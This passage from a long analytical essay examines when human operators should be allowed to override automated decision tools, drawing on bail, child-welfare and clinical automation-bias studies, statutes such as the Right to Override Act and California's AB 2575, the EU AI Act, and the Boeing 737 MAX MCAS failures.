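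Neither result comes from an experiment that gave some people discretion and withheld it from others. Hoffman and colleagues could not see job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would appear to have made an exception. The result still held when they kept only the pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs. There is also some evidence that pressuring people to follow recommendations does not undo the harm from bad overrides. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a re-election vote, judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, but misconduct rates hardly changed.

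A larger problem is that both settings favour the algorithm. The bail judges usually made up their minds from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes, so they had little information that the algorithm lacked. The hiring managers were filling simple jobs and rarely supervised the people they hired. A nurse looking at a grey, sweating patient has much better evidence against a score of 55 than most of these judges had against their algorithm's scores. Neither setting involved a system with a known fault, so the averages describe how people override a tool that is working as its designers intended, which is when overriding can help least.

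### Picking out the good deviations

The bail study also found that 10% of judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. It would be hard to write a rule that let only those judges override, because they were much like their colleagues in demographics, politics and years of experience, and they overrode the algorithm about as often and for similar-looking defendants. The one notable difference in background was that fewer of them had worked in law enforcement, which is a poor basis for deciding who may override.

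Their track records would not have reliably identified them either. Although each judge had an average of about 610 cases, the individual estimates were generally too imprecise to show how well a particular judge had done. Few hospitals or railways have hundreds of comparable decisions from each operator, with every outcome recorded. So a deployer that wants to allow overrides only by the operators who are best at them will usually not know who they are.

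It may be possible to pick out good deviations by the circumstances in which operators make them. The best evidence for this comes from child protection, where workers had to judge risk scores that a technical glitch had corrupted.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20, based on records of the family's past contact with public services. If the score for the predicted risk that a child would end up in care was 18 or more, the tool flagged the case as a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline to investigate. The county later discovered that the tool had been miscalculating some of its inputs, often by reading a family's history as zero.

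De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores for a sample of 11,802 reports and compared them with the scores workers had seen. Workers investigated 66% of all cases that carried the mandatory flag, but only 57% of those flagged by mistake. They were better at spotting danger the tool had missed. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others.

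The recalculated score is only a prediction, so agreement with it doesn't prove that the workers were right. The outcomes of the investigations are stronger evidence that the workers had noticed something real. In that same band of scores, investigators opened a case for more than half of the families whose risk the tool had understated, compared with 15% of the other families.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that the workers could still see the original records and hear the call, and that they had learned the job before the tool existed. The workers do not appear to have known about the glitch. They corrected its effects one family at a time, by looking at evidence that contradicted the score. New staff who had only worked with the score might not have managed this.

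Even so, the workers followed most of the wrong flags, and outside the highest band they did not clearly react to scores that were too high. Their record supports letting people correct errors when they have independent evidence, but it does not suggest that they will catch every error.

A known fault makes it considerably easier to identify the cases where deviation is likely to help. Once the hypothetical hospital knows that its score is unreliable for patients on beta-blockers, a nurse of ordinary skill can find those cases by checking the medication chart.

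### Other people's reliance on uniform conduct

TCAS is the best example of the value of uniform conduct, because it coordinates crews who cannot consult each other. Many other systems also need uniformity, though less acutely. For instance, a nurse who takes over a ward in the morning assumes the alarms are set as the procedure describes.

Uniformity is also a matter of fairness. Two defendants with the same record should not be treated differently because they appeared before different judges, and Angelova and colleagues found that judges with the same release rate varied considerably.

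But people don't rely equally on every setting. If a nurse calls the emergency team at 55, the team loses some time, and may be late for another patient if this happens often, but nobody is acting on the assumption that she won't call. The operators at Three Mile Island were not coordinating with another reactor either. The reason for binding pilots to TCAS therefore supports a ban only where one person's deviation disrupts what others are doing.

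People can also rely on a rule that has exceptions if everyone knows the exceptions. The emergency team can plan for calls about patients on beta-blockers as easily as for calls about scores above 70, but it cannot plan for each nurse having a private threshold. The need for predictable conduct is therefore a reason to write deviations down in advance, not necessarily to forbid them.

Deployers may also get much of the uniformity they want without forbidding deviation, because influential advice already makes conduct more alike. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received an explicit recommendation in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright argues that a recommendation changes what a judge risks by making a decision, presumably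 because a judge who followed it has some protection if the defendant reoffends.

### Waiting for the setting authority

Central correction has advantages over letting each operator work out a private remedy. The setting authority can collect reports from hundreds of sites, whereas a nurse may see two odd cases in a year. The authority can also test a change before anyone uses it, which is how engineers caught the harmful part of the early TCAS fix. It then distributes the finished fix to every operator.

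None of this guarantees a quick fix, as the slow replacement of TCAS 7.0 showed. The correction sought by the engineer at Babcock & Wilcox needed only a letter to the plants, with no new hardware or certification, and 13 months were still not enough. Waymo's update arrived quickly, but its cars kept passing school buses. The delay lasts until a fix works, and a setting authority that expects to correct a fault next month may not yet understand what it is waiting for.

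A ban can itself reduce the pressure on the setting authority to correct faults quickly, if the organisation holds its operators responsible for results while forbidding them to depart from the setting. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues warn in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) that a human overseer can protect a faulty system from scrutiny, because the overseer takes the blame for its failures and the system stays in service. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. CSX, for instance, disciplined Suber for a speeding incident that began with a software defect.

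Whether a fault is corrected soon enough also depends on how much harm the ban prevents the rest of the time. The more harm it prevents each day, the longer an occasional correction can take before the ban does more harm than good.

### The break-even condition

Discretion helps when the losses that correct deviations avoid exceed the losses that needless deviations cause. Call the share of cases in which the mandated setting gives the wrong result the *fault rate*. Then discretion helps when

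fault rate × chance of a correct deviation × loss avoided > non-fault rate × chance of a needless deviation × loss caused

Suppose operators deviate in 60% of the cases where the setting is wrong and in 5% of those where it is right. Suppose also that a needless deviation causes a loss of 1 and a correct deviation avoids a loss of 10.

At a fault rate of 1%, the left side is 0.01 × 0.6 × 10 = 0.06 and the right side is 0.99 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.0495, so allowing discretion is only slightly better than banning it. At 0.5%, the figures would be 0.03 and about 0.05, and a ban would be better. The two sides are equal at a fault rate of about 0.8%.

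Suppose a known fault raises the rate to 20%. The left side becomes 0.2 × 0.6 × 10 = 1.2 and the right side becomes 0.8 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.04. Discretion then prevents 30 times as much harm as it causes, even though the operators are no more skilled than before.

Deviations can do more good than harm even when most of them are needless. In 10,000 cases at a fault rate of 1%, operators make 60 correct deviations and 495 needless ones. A manager who reviewed them would find that staff had been wrong about nine times out of ten, and might well forbid the practice. Yet the correct deviations avoided a loss of 600, while the needless ones caused a loss of 495. To judge the balance of harm, the manager would also need to estimate how much loss each correct deviation avoids and each needless one causes.

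A ban can also be justified when a wrong deviation would do far more harm than a correct one would prevent. At Three Mile Island, leaving the pumps on unnecessarily might have overfilled the system and forced water out through the valves, whereas wrongly shutting them off melted the core. If a wrong deviation is 100 times as bad as the harm a correct one avoids, the same operators should have discretion only when the chance of a fault is above 89%. When the harms are that unequal, a strict rule against cutting back emergency cooling is easy to justify.

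Whether to allow discretion also depends on how well operators tell good cases from bad. The table gives, for three kinds of operator, the fault rate above which discretion is better than a mandate. The figures for the call workers come from De-Arteaga and colleagues, who found that workers overrode 43% of the wrong mandatory flags and 34% of all flags. I use 34% as the override rate for correct flags, which is slightly too high.

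| Operators | A missed fault is ten times as bad as a needless deviation | The two are equally bad |
|---|---|---|
| Deviate in 60% of faults and 5% of other cases | 0.8% | 7.7% |
| Child-welfare call workers (43% and 34%) | 7.3% | 44% |
| Deviate at random | 9.1% | 50% |

On these figures, the call workers look only a little better than chance. The figures are partly unfair to them, because a worker may have had a good reason to set aside a correct flag, such as a recent investigation of the same family. They also leave out the dangerous cases workers found among the lower scores, where they did best. But the table shows why the bail judges' record matters so much. If most people override almost at random, discretion is worthwhile only where faults are common or very harmful.

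The same numbers can be used to estimate how soon is "soon enough" to correct a fault. The ban saves about 0.02 per case at a fault rate of 0.5% but loses 1.16 per case at 20%, so each day with the fault cancels the benefit of about 59 ordinary days. A fault that affected all cases for more than about six days a year would make an unconditional ban worse than no ban. Few of the corrections described so far came that quickly.

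### A ban with an exception

An organisation can allow some deviations and forbid others. Suppose the invented ward has 1,000 patients with scores below 70, of whom 50 take beta-blockers. The score wrongly reassures staff about 20% of those 50 patients and 0.5% of the others. Suppose also that nurses spot faults as well as the operators in the example above, and that a missed emergency is ten times as bad as a needless call.

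| Policy below 70 | Net harm avoided, compared with a total ban |
|---|---|
| Nobody may call the team | 0 |
| Nurses may call for any patient | 39 |
| Nurses may call only for patients on beta-blockers | 58 |
| Nurses must call for every patient on beta-blockers | 60 |

The narrow exception does better than general freedom because it keeps the ban for the 950 patients whose scores are mostly reliable. A total ban does worst because operators must treat the 50 patients as though nobody had discovered the fault.

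A standing order to call for every patient on beta-blockers does slightly better still, because at a fault rate of 20%, a nurse who withholds calls does more harm by missing emergencies than she prevents by avoiding wasted visits. This assumes that each needless call is equally burdensome, but 40 of them might exhaust a small team. The hospital could also be unsure of the 20% figure, and may then prefer to leave the decision to the nurse.

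A general ban can be sound when faults are rare, when operators judge badly or when a wrong deviation would be disastrous. But those reasons don't automatically apply under conditions known to cause a fault, where the fault rate is much higher than the one that justified the ban. In the ward's case, a ban that covers those conditions is not sound. TCAS was different because pilots could not tell which encounters would trigger the flaw.

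### Whether operators can recognise the conditions

An exception is useful only if operators know when it applies and are willing to act on it. *Automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong, can prevent both. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the system didn't flag it, from errors of commission, in which they act on a wrong recommendation. In the break-even condition, automation bias lowers the chance of a correct deviation.

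Sarah Jabbour and colleagues measured this effect in medicine before the current generation of AI tools. In their trial, published in 2023, hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with acute breathing problems from short case descriptions and were free to ignore the AI's predictions. MDedge reports that 226 clinicians saw the predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that, compared with no AI, normal predictions with explanations raised accuracy by more than four percentage points, while systematically biased ones lowered it by about nine, even with explanations.

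In a second study from 2023, 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans, with and without AI assistance. Bauer (2026) cites it in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, a paper on liability for AI oversight. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the mistakes the clinicians made with the AI's help, which is a share of the remaining errors, not an error rate. *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2023) reported that the clinicians performed better overall with the AI, so the study does not support taking the tool away. It does suggest that people often follow a useful tool when it is wrong.

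Newer systems have not removed the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors, all trained in AI. Half received error-free advice from a language model and scored 84.9% for diagnostic accuracy. The other half received flawed advice and scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The trial shows that training in AI did not make the doctors immune to flawed advice, but it can't show whether that advice was worse than none, because every doctor received advice.

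These trials test whether people notice an error that nobody has mentioned. When a fault is known, the deployer can warn people about it specifically, and "this score is unreliable for patients on beta-blockers" should be much easier to act on than a general reminder to stay alert. None of the trials tested such a warning, so how much it would help is uncertain. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) aims to match doctors' scrutiny to the accuracy of the advice, which is a sensible goal for this kind of work. Its trial enrolled 72 doctors to test a prompt designed to do this.

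Another option is to hide the tool's output when it is likely to mislead. Wang and colleagues proposed this for AI diagnoses and estimated that it would cut automation bias by 41.7%. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence collaborative performance* (2026) reports a simulation in which hiding the output helped when the human was better than the AI, but leaving it visible was preferable when the AI was better. On the ward, hiding the score for patients on beta-blockers would therefore make sense only if nurses assessed those patients more accurately without it.

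People may also keep following a tool after it has changed in a way they could see. *Risk Assessment as Policy* examines a tool that advised American immigration officers on whether to detain people. In June 2017, the tool stopped recommending release. Recommendations to detain became much more common, but officers became only slightly more likely to override them, and supervisors offset some of that increase by overruling more of the officers' decisions to release. This was a policy change, not a software fault, and some officers may have agreed with it. Still, it suggests that permission to override may not be enough when a setting goes wrong.

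Chiodo and colleagues, drawing on work by Sterz and others, list what an effective overseer needs: an adequate understanding of the system, the self-control to act on their own judgement, the power to intervene, and intentions that fit the purpose of the oversight. Lifting a ban provides only the power to intervene. Bauer argues that people lose the capability to oversee a system precisely when the system is good, and a long-standing ban could speed up that loss by giving operators no practice in using their own judgement. The Allegheny call workers had learned to assess families before they saw a score. A deployer that plans to restore discretion once a fault appears has to maintain such skills while the ban is in force.

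Some faults give no sign that an operator could look for, so permission to drive by hand "when the program is about to lose a restriction" would have been useless to Suber. CSX could have tied an exception to something he could see, for instance by letting engineers drive by hand starting several miles before any temporary restriction. If no visible condition matches the fault closely enough, the setting authority must decide whether the system still prevents more harm than it causes or should stay off until somebody repairs it.

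## Legal and professional rights to deviate

A nurse who calls the emergency team at a score of 55 may have to justify the call to her manager, and perhaps later to a court. An exception in the hospital's procedure would help her with the manager, but the hospital can withdraw it at any time. Legislators and regulators can give her firmer protection through a *deviation right*, a rule that permits an operator to depart from a mandated setting under stated conditions.

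A right to deviate has five parts: who holds it, what triggers it, how far it reaches, what the holder must report, and what protects the holder afterwards. One badly drafted part can make the other four ineffective. For example, if a nurse may override any score for any reason, but only with a doctor's agreement, the doctor holds the right.

### Pilots, ships and reactors

Operators in aviation, shipping and nuclear power have had rights to deviate from rules for decades. The table sets out one from each field: section 91.3 of the US aviation regulations (14 CFR 91.3), Rule 2 of the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, and paragraphs (x) and (y) of the US rule on reactor licences (10 CFR 50.54).

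| | US pilot | Ship at sea | US reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder | The pilot in command | In practice, whoever is navigating the vessel | The company holding the licence, once a licensed senior operator approves |
| Trigger | An in-flight emergency requiring immediate action | Special circumstances that make a departure necessary to avoid immediate danger | An emergency in which the public needs protection immediately and no adequate action within the licence is immediately apparent |
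| Reach | Any rule in Part 91 (the general flight rules), as far as the emergency requires | The collision regulations | Licence conditions and technical specifications, if the action is reasonable |
| Report | In writing, if the regulator asks | None under Rule 2 | A separate rule requires a call to the regulator within an hour |
| Protection | The deviation is lawful | None stated | The deviation is lawful |

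The pilot's right to deviate is the simplest, but it is narrower than people often assume. In an emergency, 14 CFR 91.3 lets a pilot deviate from the rules of Part 91. An airline's own procedures are not among those rules, so section 91.3 alone does not release a pilot from them. Airline pilots have a separate emergency authority, 14 CFR 121.557, that covers prescribed operating procedures.

Rule 2 is more a warning that obedience is no excuse than a right to deviate. Suppose two ships meet head-on. The regulations tell each to turn to starboard, but one has rocks on that side. If its captain turns onto the rocks, he can't defend himself by quoting the regulations, because Rule 2 also holds him responsible for neglecting any precaution that the special circumstances required. If he turns to port without good reason and hits the other ship, he is at fault for breaking the regulations. Rule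 2 doesn't protect him if he misjudges whether the circumstances are special.

The reactor rule is the only one of the three that requires permission. Getting it takes little time, because the person who gives it holds a senior licence and works on the same shift. The requirement also lets a second qualified person catch a mistake before the operator acts, which matters in the nuclear industry because operator error contributed to the Three Mile Island accident.

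All three rights depend on immediate danger, so they may not cover a fault that causes harm slowly and repeatedly. An engineer who hears that Trip Optimizer has dropped speed restrictions on other trains is not in an emergency when he climbs into the cab. On the hypothetical ward, the score is falsely reassuring for ten of the 50 patients on beta-blockers, but none of them is visibly in danger until they start to deteriorate. A right modelled on the pilot's would not let the nurse act until then, but she needs to act earlier.

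The emergency argument also gets weaker each time the fault recurs. By the tenth occurrence, the operator has had plenty of time to ask for a correction, and a nuclear licensee with a lasting problem is supposed to apply for a licence amendment. Requiring operators to request corrections is sensible if the authority responds quickly. If it takes months, operators are left with a faulty setting and no emergency to justify deviating from it. A right to deviate because of a known fault therefore needs a different trigger, such as a credible report of the fault together with a condition that operators can recognise.

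### Nurses who need a doctor's permission

*When AI Overrules the Nurses Caring for You* (Lisa Bannon, The Wall Street Journal, 2023) describes a case much like the hypothetical one. Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, received an alert that a patient had sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. She was sure it was wrong. The alert relied partly on a high white blood cell count, which the patient's leukaemia could explain. Hospital rules required nurses to follow the sepsis protocol after an alert. Beebe could override it with a doctor's approval, but she said she faced discipline if she turned out to be mistaken. She drew the patient's blood as the protocol required, and the alert proved to be wrong.

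Bannon also reported a survey of 1,042 nurses by their union, National Nurses United. About a quarter said that an algorithm had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' interests. Of these, 17% said they could override it, 34% said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor, and 31% said they were not allowed to override it. These percentages are a poor guide to how common such rules are, because they rest on about 250 people and the union, which Beebe represented, campaigns on this subject. The survey does show that some nurses work under such rules, or believe they do.

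A permission rule can be reasonable, because a doctor may know something that the nurse doesn't, and an unnecessary blood test is worth accepting to catch sepsis early. But the nurse has to find the doctor first, which is harder on a night ward than in a reactor control room, and in Beebe's account she would still have been held responsible for the result.

### The Right to Override Act

On 9 October 2025, U.S. Senators Markey and Blumenthal proposed a much wider right in the *Right to Override Act* (S. 2997). The bill would apply to any algorithm that supports clinical decisions, including simple ones based on practice guidelines.

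The U.S. Senate bill would give the right to override to licensed, registered or certified health care professionals, including those who decide on coverage for a health plan. Licensed case managers at a company like naviHealth would therefore have it. Professionals could use the right when, in their own judgement, an override is appropriate for the patient or necessary to comply with the law. They would not need an emergency, so the right would cover a slow, repeated fault.

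The bill's reach is less clear. It defines an override as "making a decision contrary to such output". On the hypothetical ward, the output is the score of 55, but the hospital's written procedure forbids the call. The hospital might argue that a nurse who made the call disobeyed a human rule and did not override an algorithm. It would probably lose, because the bill also requires a policy that keeps outputs from replacing professionals' independent judgement. A clearer definition would cover procedures that tell staff what to do at a given output. The nurse still could not change the threshold for the next patient under any reading of the bill.

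She would not have to report her override either. Her employer would have to accept feedback, including on outputs that staff frequently override, and set up a committee with at least as many non-managers as managers. The committee would meet at least quarterly and send its findings to the employer, which would have to review them but not act on them. The bill would therefore let staff work around the fault without ensuring that anyone corrected it.

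The protection against retaliation is the strongest part. An employer could not take an "adverse employment action" against a professional for a permitted override, which includes poor appraisals, heavier schedules and missed promotions as well as dismissal. This would address much of the subtle pressure that professionals can face to meet a target. The employer's policy would also have to prohibit sharing data on how often an identifiable person overrides the system, except to inform patients about their care or in legal proceedings. Civil penalties for retaliation would be up to $76,987 per violation and $769,870 for repeat violations, and employees could sue.

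But the section on employment actions protects only overrides, so a nurse who relied on a wrong score would have no equivalent protection. Under the exception for legal proceedings, a patient's lawyer could also use a nurse's override record in a malpractice case.

The Senate sent the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, and it appears to have gone no further. It will lapse in early January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless both houses pass it first.

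### California's AB 2575

In California, Assemblymember Liz Ortega's AB 2575 took a similar idea further by protecting workers who followed the system as well as those who overrode it. The California Nurses Association and the state's labour federation co-sponsored the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 2575* (2026) gives Ortega's argument for it, which is that employers press health workers to defer to AI and the workers risk the blame when its recommendations fail. Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575 rage against the machine* quotes her as calling this a "double bind".

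AB 2575 would also have limited how a company could defend itself in court. If an AI tool contributes to a patient's injury, its developer may argue that the nurse should have overridden it and that her failure to do so was a *superseding cause*, a later event that frees the developer from all liability. The bill would have barred that argument for anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed the tool. National Nurses United said this would stop companies from scapegoating workers.

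Despite this bar, defendants could still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of other people, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575* (2026). If a jury found the nurse 40% responsible for an injury and the vendor 60%, the vendor could use her share to reduce its own liability, but could not use her mistake to escape liability entirely. The bar also applied only to a failure to override. If a nurse overrode a correct output and the patient was harmed, the vendor could still argue that her decision broke the chain of causation.

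### The objections

The opponents included hospitals, insurers, technology companies and even the California Medical Association, whose doctors would also have gained protection. The California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), the coalition's letter to the state senate, makes three main objections.

The most serious objection is that hospitals could no longer correct workers' bad judgement. The coalition wrote that the bill would let workers override systems without review, and that a hospital would risk liability if it responded to a harmful override with peer review or discipline. Ortega replied, according to Capitol Weekly, that nurses would still have to meet the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably competent professional would do.

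The bill's wording supports Ortega in this exchange. By April the bill prohibited only retaliation "based solely on" a worker's override or reliance, and it expressly preserved the duty to meet the standard of care. A hospital could therefore have disciplined a nurse for a careless override. But it would have had to persuade the state's Labor Commissioner that carelessness was the reason, and some managers would have avoided that risk by not disciplining the nurse.

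The coalition also objected to the paperwork, which would have required employers to tell staff about each system's inputs, training data, validation and known limitations. It pointed out in its letter that many of these categories make no sense for older software that was not trained on data. This is a fair complaint about the form, though a hospital could presumably have marked those categories "not applicable".

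Its third objection was that the liability rules would make hospitals question whether to keep using beneficial tools. Some probably would, although the prohibition left them most of their other defences. Whether they would keep using the tools depends on how much current use relies on shifting the cost of errors to staff, which neither side measured.

Developers focused on an early clause that barred employers from using technology to "replace or limit" professional judgement. The industry group TechNet and two allied organisations argued that software that finds tumours on scans had replaced part of radiologists' judgement for over a decade, with great benefit. The Assembly's privacy committee proposed removing the clause, narrowing the definition of the tools covered, and adding the word "solely".

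That last concession may have contributed to Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of AB 2575 on 30 September 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), he considered the "solely based on" test impractical and said that the Labor Commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care. Both criticisms are sensible. An employer can nearly always find another reason to discipline someone, so a worker would struggle to prove that the override was the only one. Newsom supported the bill's aims and urged the legislature to try again.

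California's governor signed three related bills. AB 1979, effective from 1 January 2027, requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' ability to exercise independent judgement when AI informs care, according to Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026). Holland & Knight describes a more demanding duty, to ensure that clinicians do exercise that judgement, since a nurse may be able to disagree with a score but never do so. SB 503 requires developers to tell health care providers about foreseeable risks. From July 2027, SB 947 bars employers from disciplining anyone based solely on software output, which would help a nurse whose hospital automatically ranked staff by how often they followed the score.

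California clinicians therefore have a law that supports their judgement, but they did not get AB 2575's specific protection from retaliation or its rule against blaming them for failing to override.

### The two pulls of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to build in the power to override them, and Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But Article 26 also requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions.

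The two articles are compatible if the provider states in its instructions when staff should set the system's output aside. It can do this because it writes the instructions, which must describe the oversight measures. A nurse who sets the output aside in those cases is following the instructions. Bauer reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines on classification, adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person cannot in fact overturn its output.

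The difficulty comes when a hospital discovers a fault that the instructions don't mention. Once it knows about the beta-blockers, it has four options:

- It can leave each nurse to override the score one patient at a time, which Article 14 anticipates.
- It can adopt a standing exception that lets nurses call the team for any patient on beta-blockers.
- It can have the threshold changed, at the risk of becoming the system's provider under Article 25 if this counts as a substantial modification.
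- It can suspend the system and report the risk, as Article 26 requires if use according to the instructions may present one.

The standing exception did far better than a total ban in the earlier comparison of policies, and it is probably lawful, because Article 26 lets deployers organise their own staff for oversight. But a hospital that writes such an exception also documents its reason to think that the score is dangerous for some patients. If the danger exceeds what is reasonable and acceptable for the system's purpose, the hospital has to suspend use. Article 26 does not provide for suspending use only for the affected patients, so under a literal reading the hospital would also have to stop using the score for the 950 patients for whom it mostly works. Guidance that permitted partial suspension would remove a reason for hospitals to avoid investigating faults.

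Neither article protects the nurse from her employer. The Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report infringements, but overriding a system is not the same as reporting an infringement. A hospital that punished every override would have trouble showing that its overseers had the authority Article 26 requires, but that would be a matter between the hospital and the regulator, and it might not help the nurse get her job back.

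These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, the amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as employment and education. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, they start on 2 August 2028. The ward's score, as medical software, would probably belong to the second group.

European law on defective products is more generous to patients than AB 2575 would have been. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a revised Product Liability Directive that covers software. Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability to an injured person is not reduced when someone else's act or omission contributed to the harm. A vendor whose faulty score injured a patient would owe full compensation even if the nurse should have caught the error. National law may let the vendor recover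 part of the money from the nurse or, more likely, the hospital.

### Rights that operators cannot use

An operator can have a written right to deviate and still be unable to use it, most obviously for lack of time. A right to hold fire would have been little use to the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado if they really had less than ten seconds. The Right to Override Act requires employers to allow overrides "in a timely manner", which would presumably rule out a long search for a doctor. But it does not require them to give a nurse fewer patients, and California's health committee lists time pressure among the things that keep clinicians from assessing an output properly.

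The second obstacle is a lack of information. A nurse has little reason to doubt a score of 55 if nobody has told her what goes into it. The disclosures in AB 2575 would have helped, because a list of inputs with four vital signs and no medicines would strongly suggest to anyone who knows what beta-blockers do that the score could be wrong for a patient taking them. An annual inventory of dozens of systems would help much less, since she would have to remember the relevant entry during a night shift.

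The third obstacle is liability whichever way she chooses. Suppose that a needless call does harm of 1 and a missed emergency does harm of 10, and that the nurse minds these harms as much as harm to herself. Suppose also that she may suffer a personal penalty of 20 if her decision turns out to be wrong. With the penalties added to the costs, the threshold rule gives:

| The nurse is punished for | She calls if the chance of an emergency is above |
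|---|---|
| Nothing | 9% |
| Needless calls only | 68% |
| Missed emergencies only | 3% |
| Either mistake | 41% |

The right threshold for patients is a 9% risk. Those on beta-blockers have a 20% risk, so a nurse who fears no punishment will call for them. She will not call if she fears the same large penalty for calling needlessly as for failing to call. That penalty looks even-handed, but it makes the two mistakes seem almost equally bad, which raises her threshold above 20%.

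Protecting only overrides has a drawback too. If the nurse risks punishment for missing an emergency but never for a needless call, she will call at 3%, which is too often. On this point AB 2575, which protected reliance as well as overrides, is better than the Right to Override Act. The standard-of-care clause also makes sense, because an employer that punishes carelessness but not bad luck gives the nurse a reason to assess the patient properly without pushing her towards either decision. Employment law can't supply all of this protection, since patients and licensing boards may still bring their own cases.

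### A model of penalties and oversight

Bauer's September 2026 paper concerns a different kind of liability, which a company takes on through its promises to clients. A firm that sells AI-assisted expert work may claim that skilled people stand ready to catch the AI's errors, but the client can't see whether those people are able to. The firm can make its claim credible by promising to pay a large sum if the work fails, because a firm with capable overseers will correct more of the AI's failures and so expects to pay less often.

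The sum has to exceed the client's loss, because clients cannot prove every failure. In Bauer's model, the smallest sufficient promise, as a multiple of the loss, is

*m* = 1 / (θ₀ × (1 − ξκ))

θ₀ is the basic chance of proving a failure, ξ measures how far the AI doing the work and the AI checking it share an underlying model, and κ is the share of errors they have in common. If θ₀ is 0.8 and ξκ is 0.25, the chance of proving a failure is 0.6, so the firm must promise about 1.67 times the loss. If the two AIs shared no errors, 1.25 times the loss would be enough.

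Courts may refuse to enforce a promise that large. English courts strike down a contractual penalty if it is out of all proportion to the other party's legitimate interest. Bauer supposes that keeping human overseers capable could count as such an interest. This is circular, because courts will recognise the interest only if the market rewards real oversight, and the market can reward it only if courts enforce large promises.

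The circle has two stable outcomes in his calibration for England. If people expect courts to enforce more than 1.77 times the loss, expectations rise and large promises become normal. If they expect less, expectations fall until courts award only the actual loss, and no firm can prove that its oversight is real. When insurers withdraw, they can push the market from the first outcome to the second by leaving firms too little money to back their promises. If the withdrawal lasts long enough, the market does not recover when insurers return.

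The mathematics depends on the large assumptions that firms always write the largest promise the law could allow and that courts can observe whether the market distinguishes good overseers from bad ones. Bauer chose the numbers to fit legal sources rather than estimating them from data, and he knows of no court that has recognised the interest on which the model depends. A computer has checked part of the proof, but that confirms only that the conclusions follow from the assumptions. Bauer discloses that he runs a compliance firm. He concedes that the trap may be easy to escape, because the parties can make oversight a direct contractual duty instead of relying on a penalty.

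The model is most useful for explaining why a buyer should not simply trust a provider's claim that its human overseers can override the AI. It does not cover how the provider treats those overseers. A firm that has promised to pay 1.67 times the loss has good reason to employ capable overseers, but also more reason to discipline whichever of them made the last decision.

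## What makes an override work

Permission to deviate is useless without a control that works. An *override* is a deviation made through a control or procedure provided for it, and it has to meet four conditions:

1. The operator can recognise when to use it.
2. The operator can reach it in time.
3. It takes effect in the very state that the fault has created.
4. It ends in a safe *fallback state*, the condition in which the system is left afterwards, without removing other protections.

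On the hypothetical ward, a call to the emergency team meets all four conditions once the hospital allows it. The medication chart shows which patients take beta-blockers, the phone is close by, the team comes whatever the score is, and the score stays in use for the other patients. The CN engineer's attempt to take over from Trip Optimizer failed the third condition because the malfunction that prompted it also stopped the controls from responding.

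An override fails if any one condition fails, so the chances multiply:

chance of success = chance of recognising the fault × chance of acting in time × chance that the control takes effect × chance that the fallback is safe

Each factor is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. If each of the four is 90%, the override works 66% of the time. For it to work 99% of the time, the factors have to average about 99.75%. American regulators assumed a 99% success rate for the override on the Boeing 737 MAX while they waited for a repair, and the second of the aircraft's two fatal crashes happened during that wait.

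### How MCAS acted on one sensor

Pilots control the pitch of a 737 with two surfaces at the tail. The control column moves the elevators, and the larger stabiliser sets the attitude the aircraft tends to hold when nobody pushes or pulls the column. Adjusting the stabiliser is called trimming. Pilots can trim with electric switches on the column or by turning wheels by hand, as SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* explains.

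The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software that automatically trimmed the nose down when the wings met the air at too steep an angle during manual flight. Boeing added it for certification reasons, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. The 737 MAX had two sensors for this angle of attack, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly indicated a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down in level flight.

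MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down for up to ten seconds at a time. The pilots could stop and reverse the movement with their electric switches, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they let go. On 29 October 2018, the crew of Lion Air flight 610 fought more than 20 activations before their aircraft crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board.

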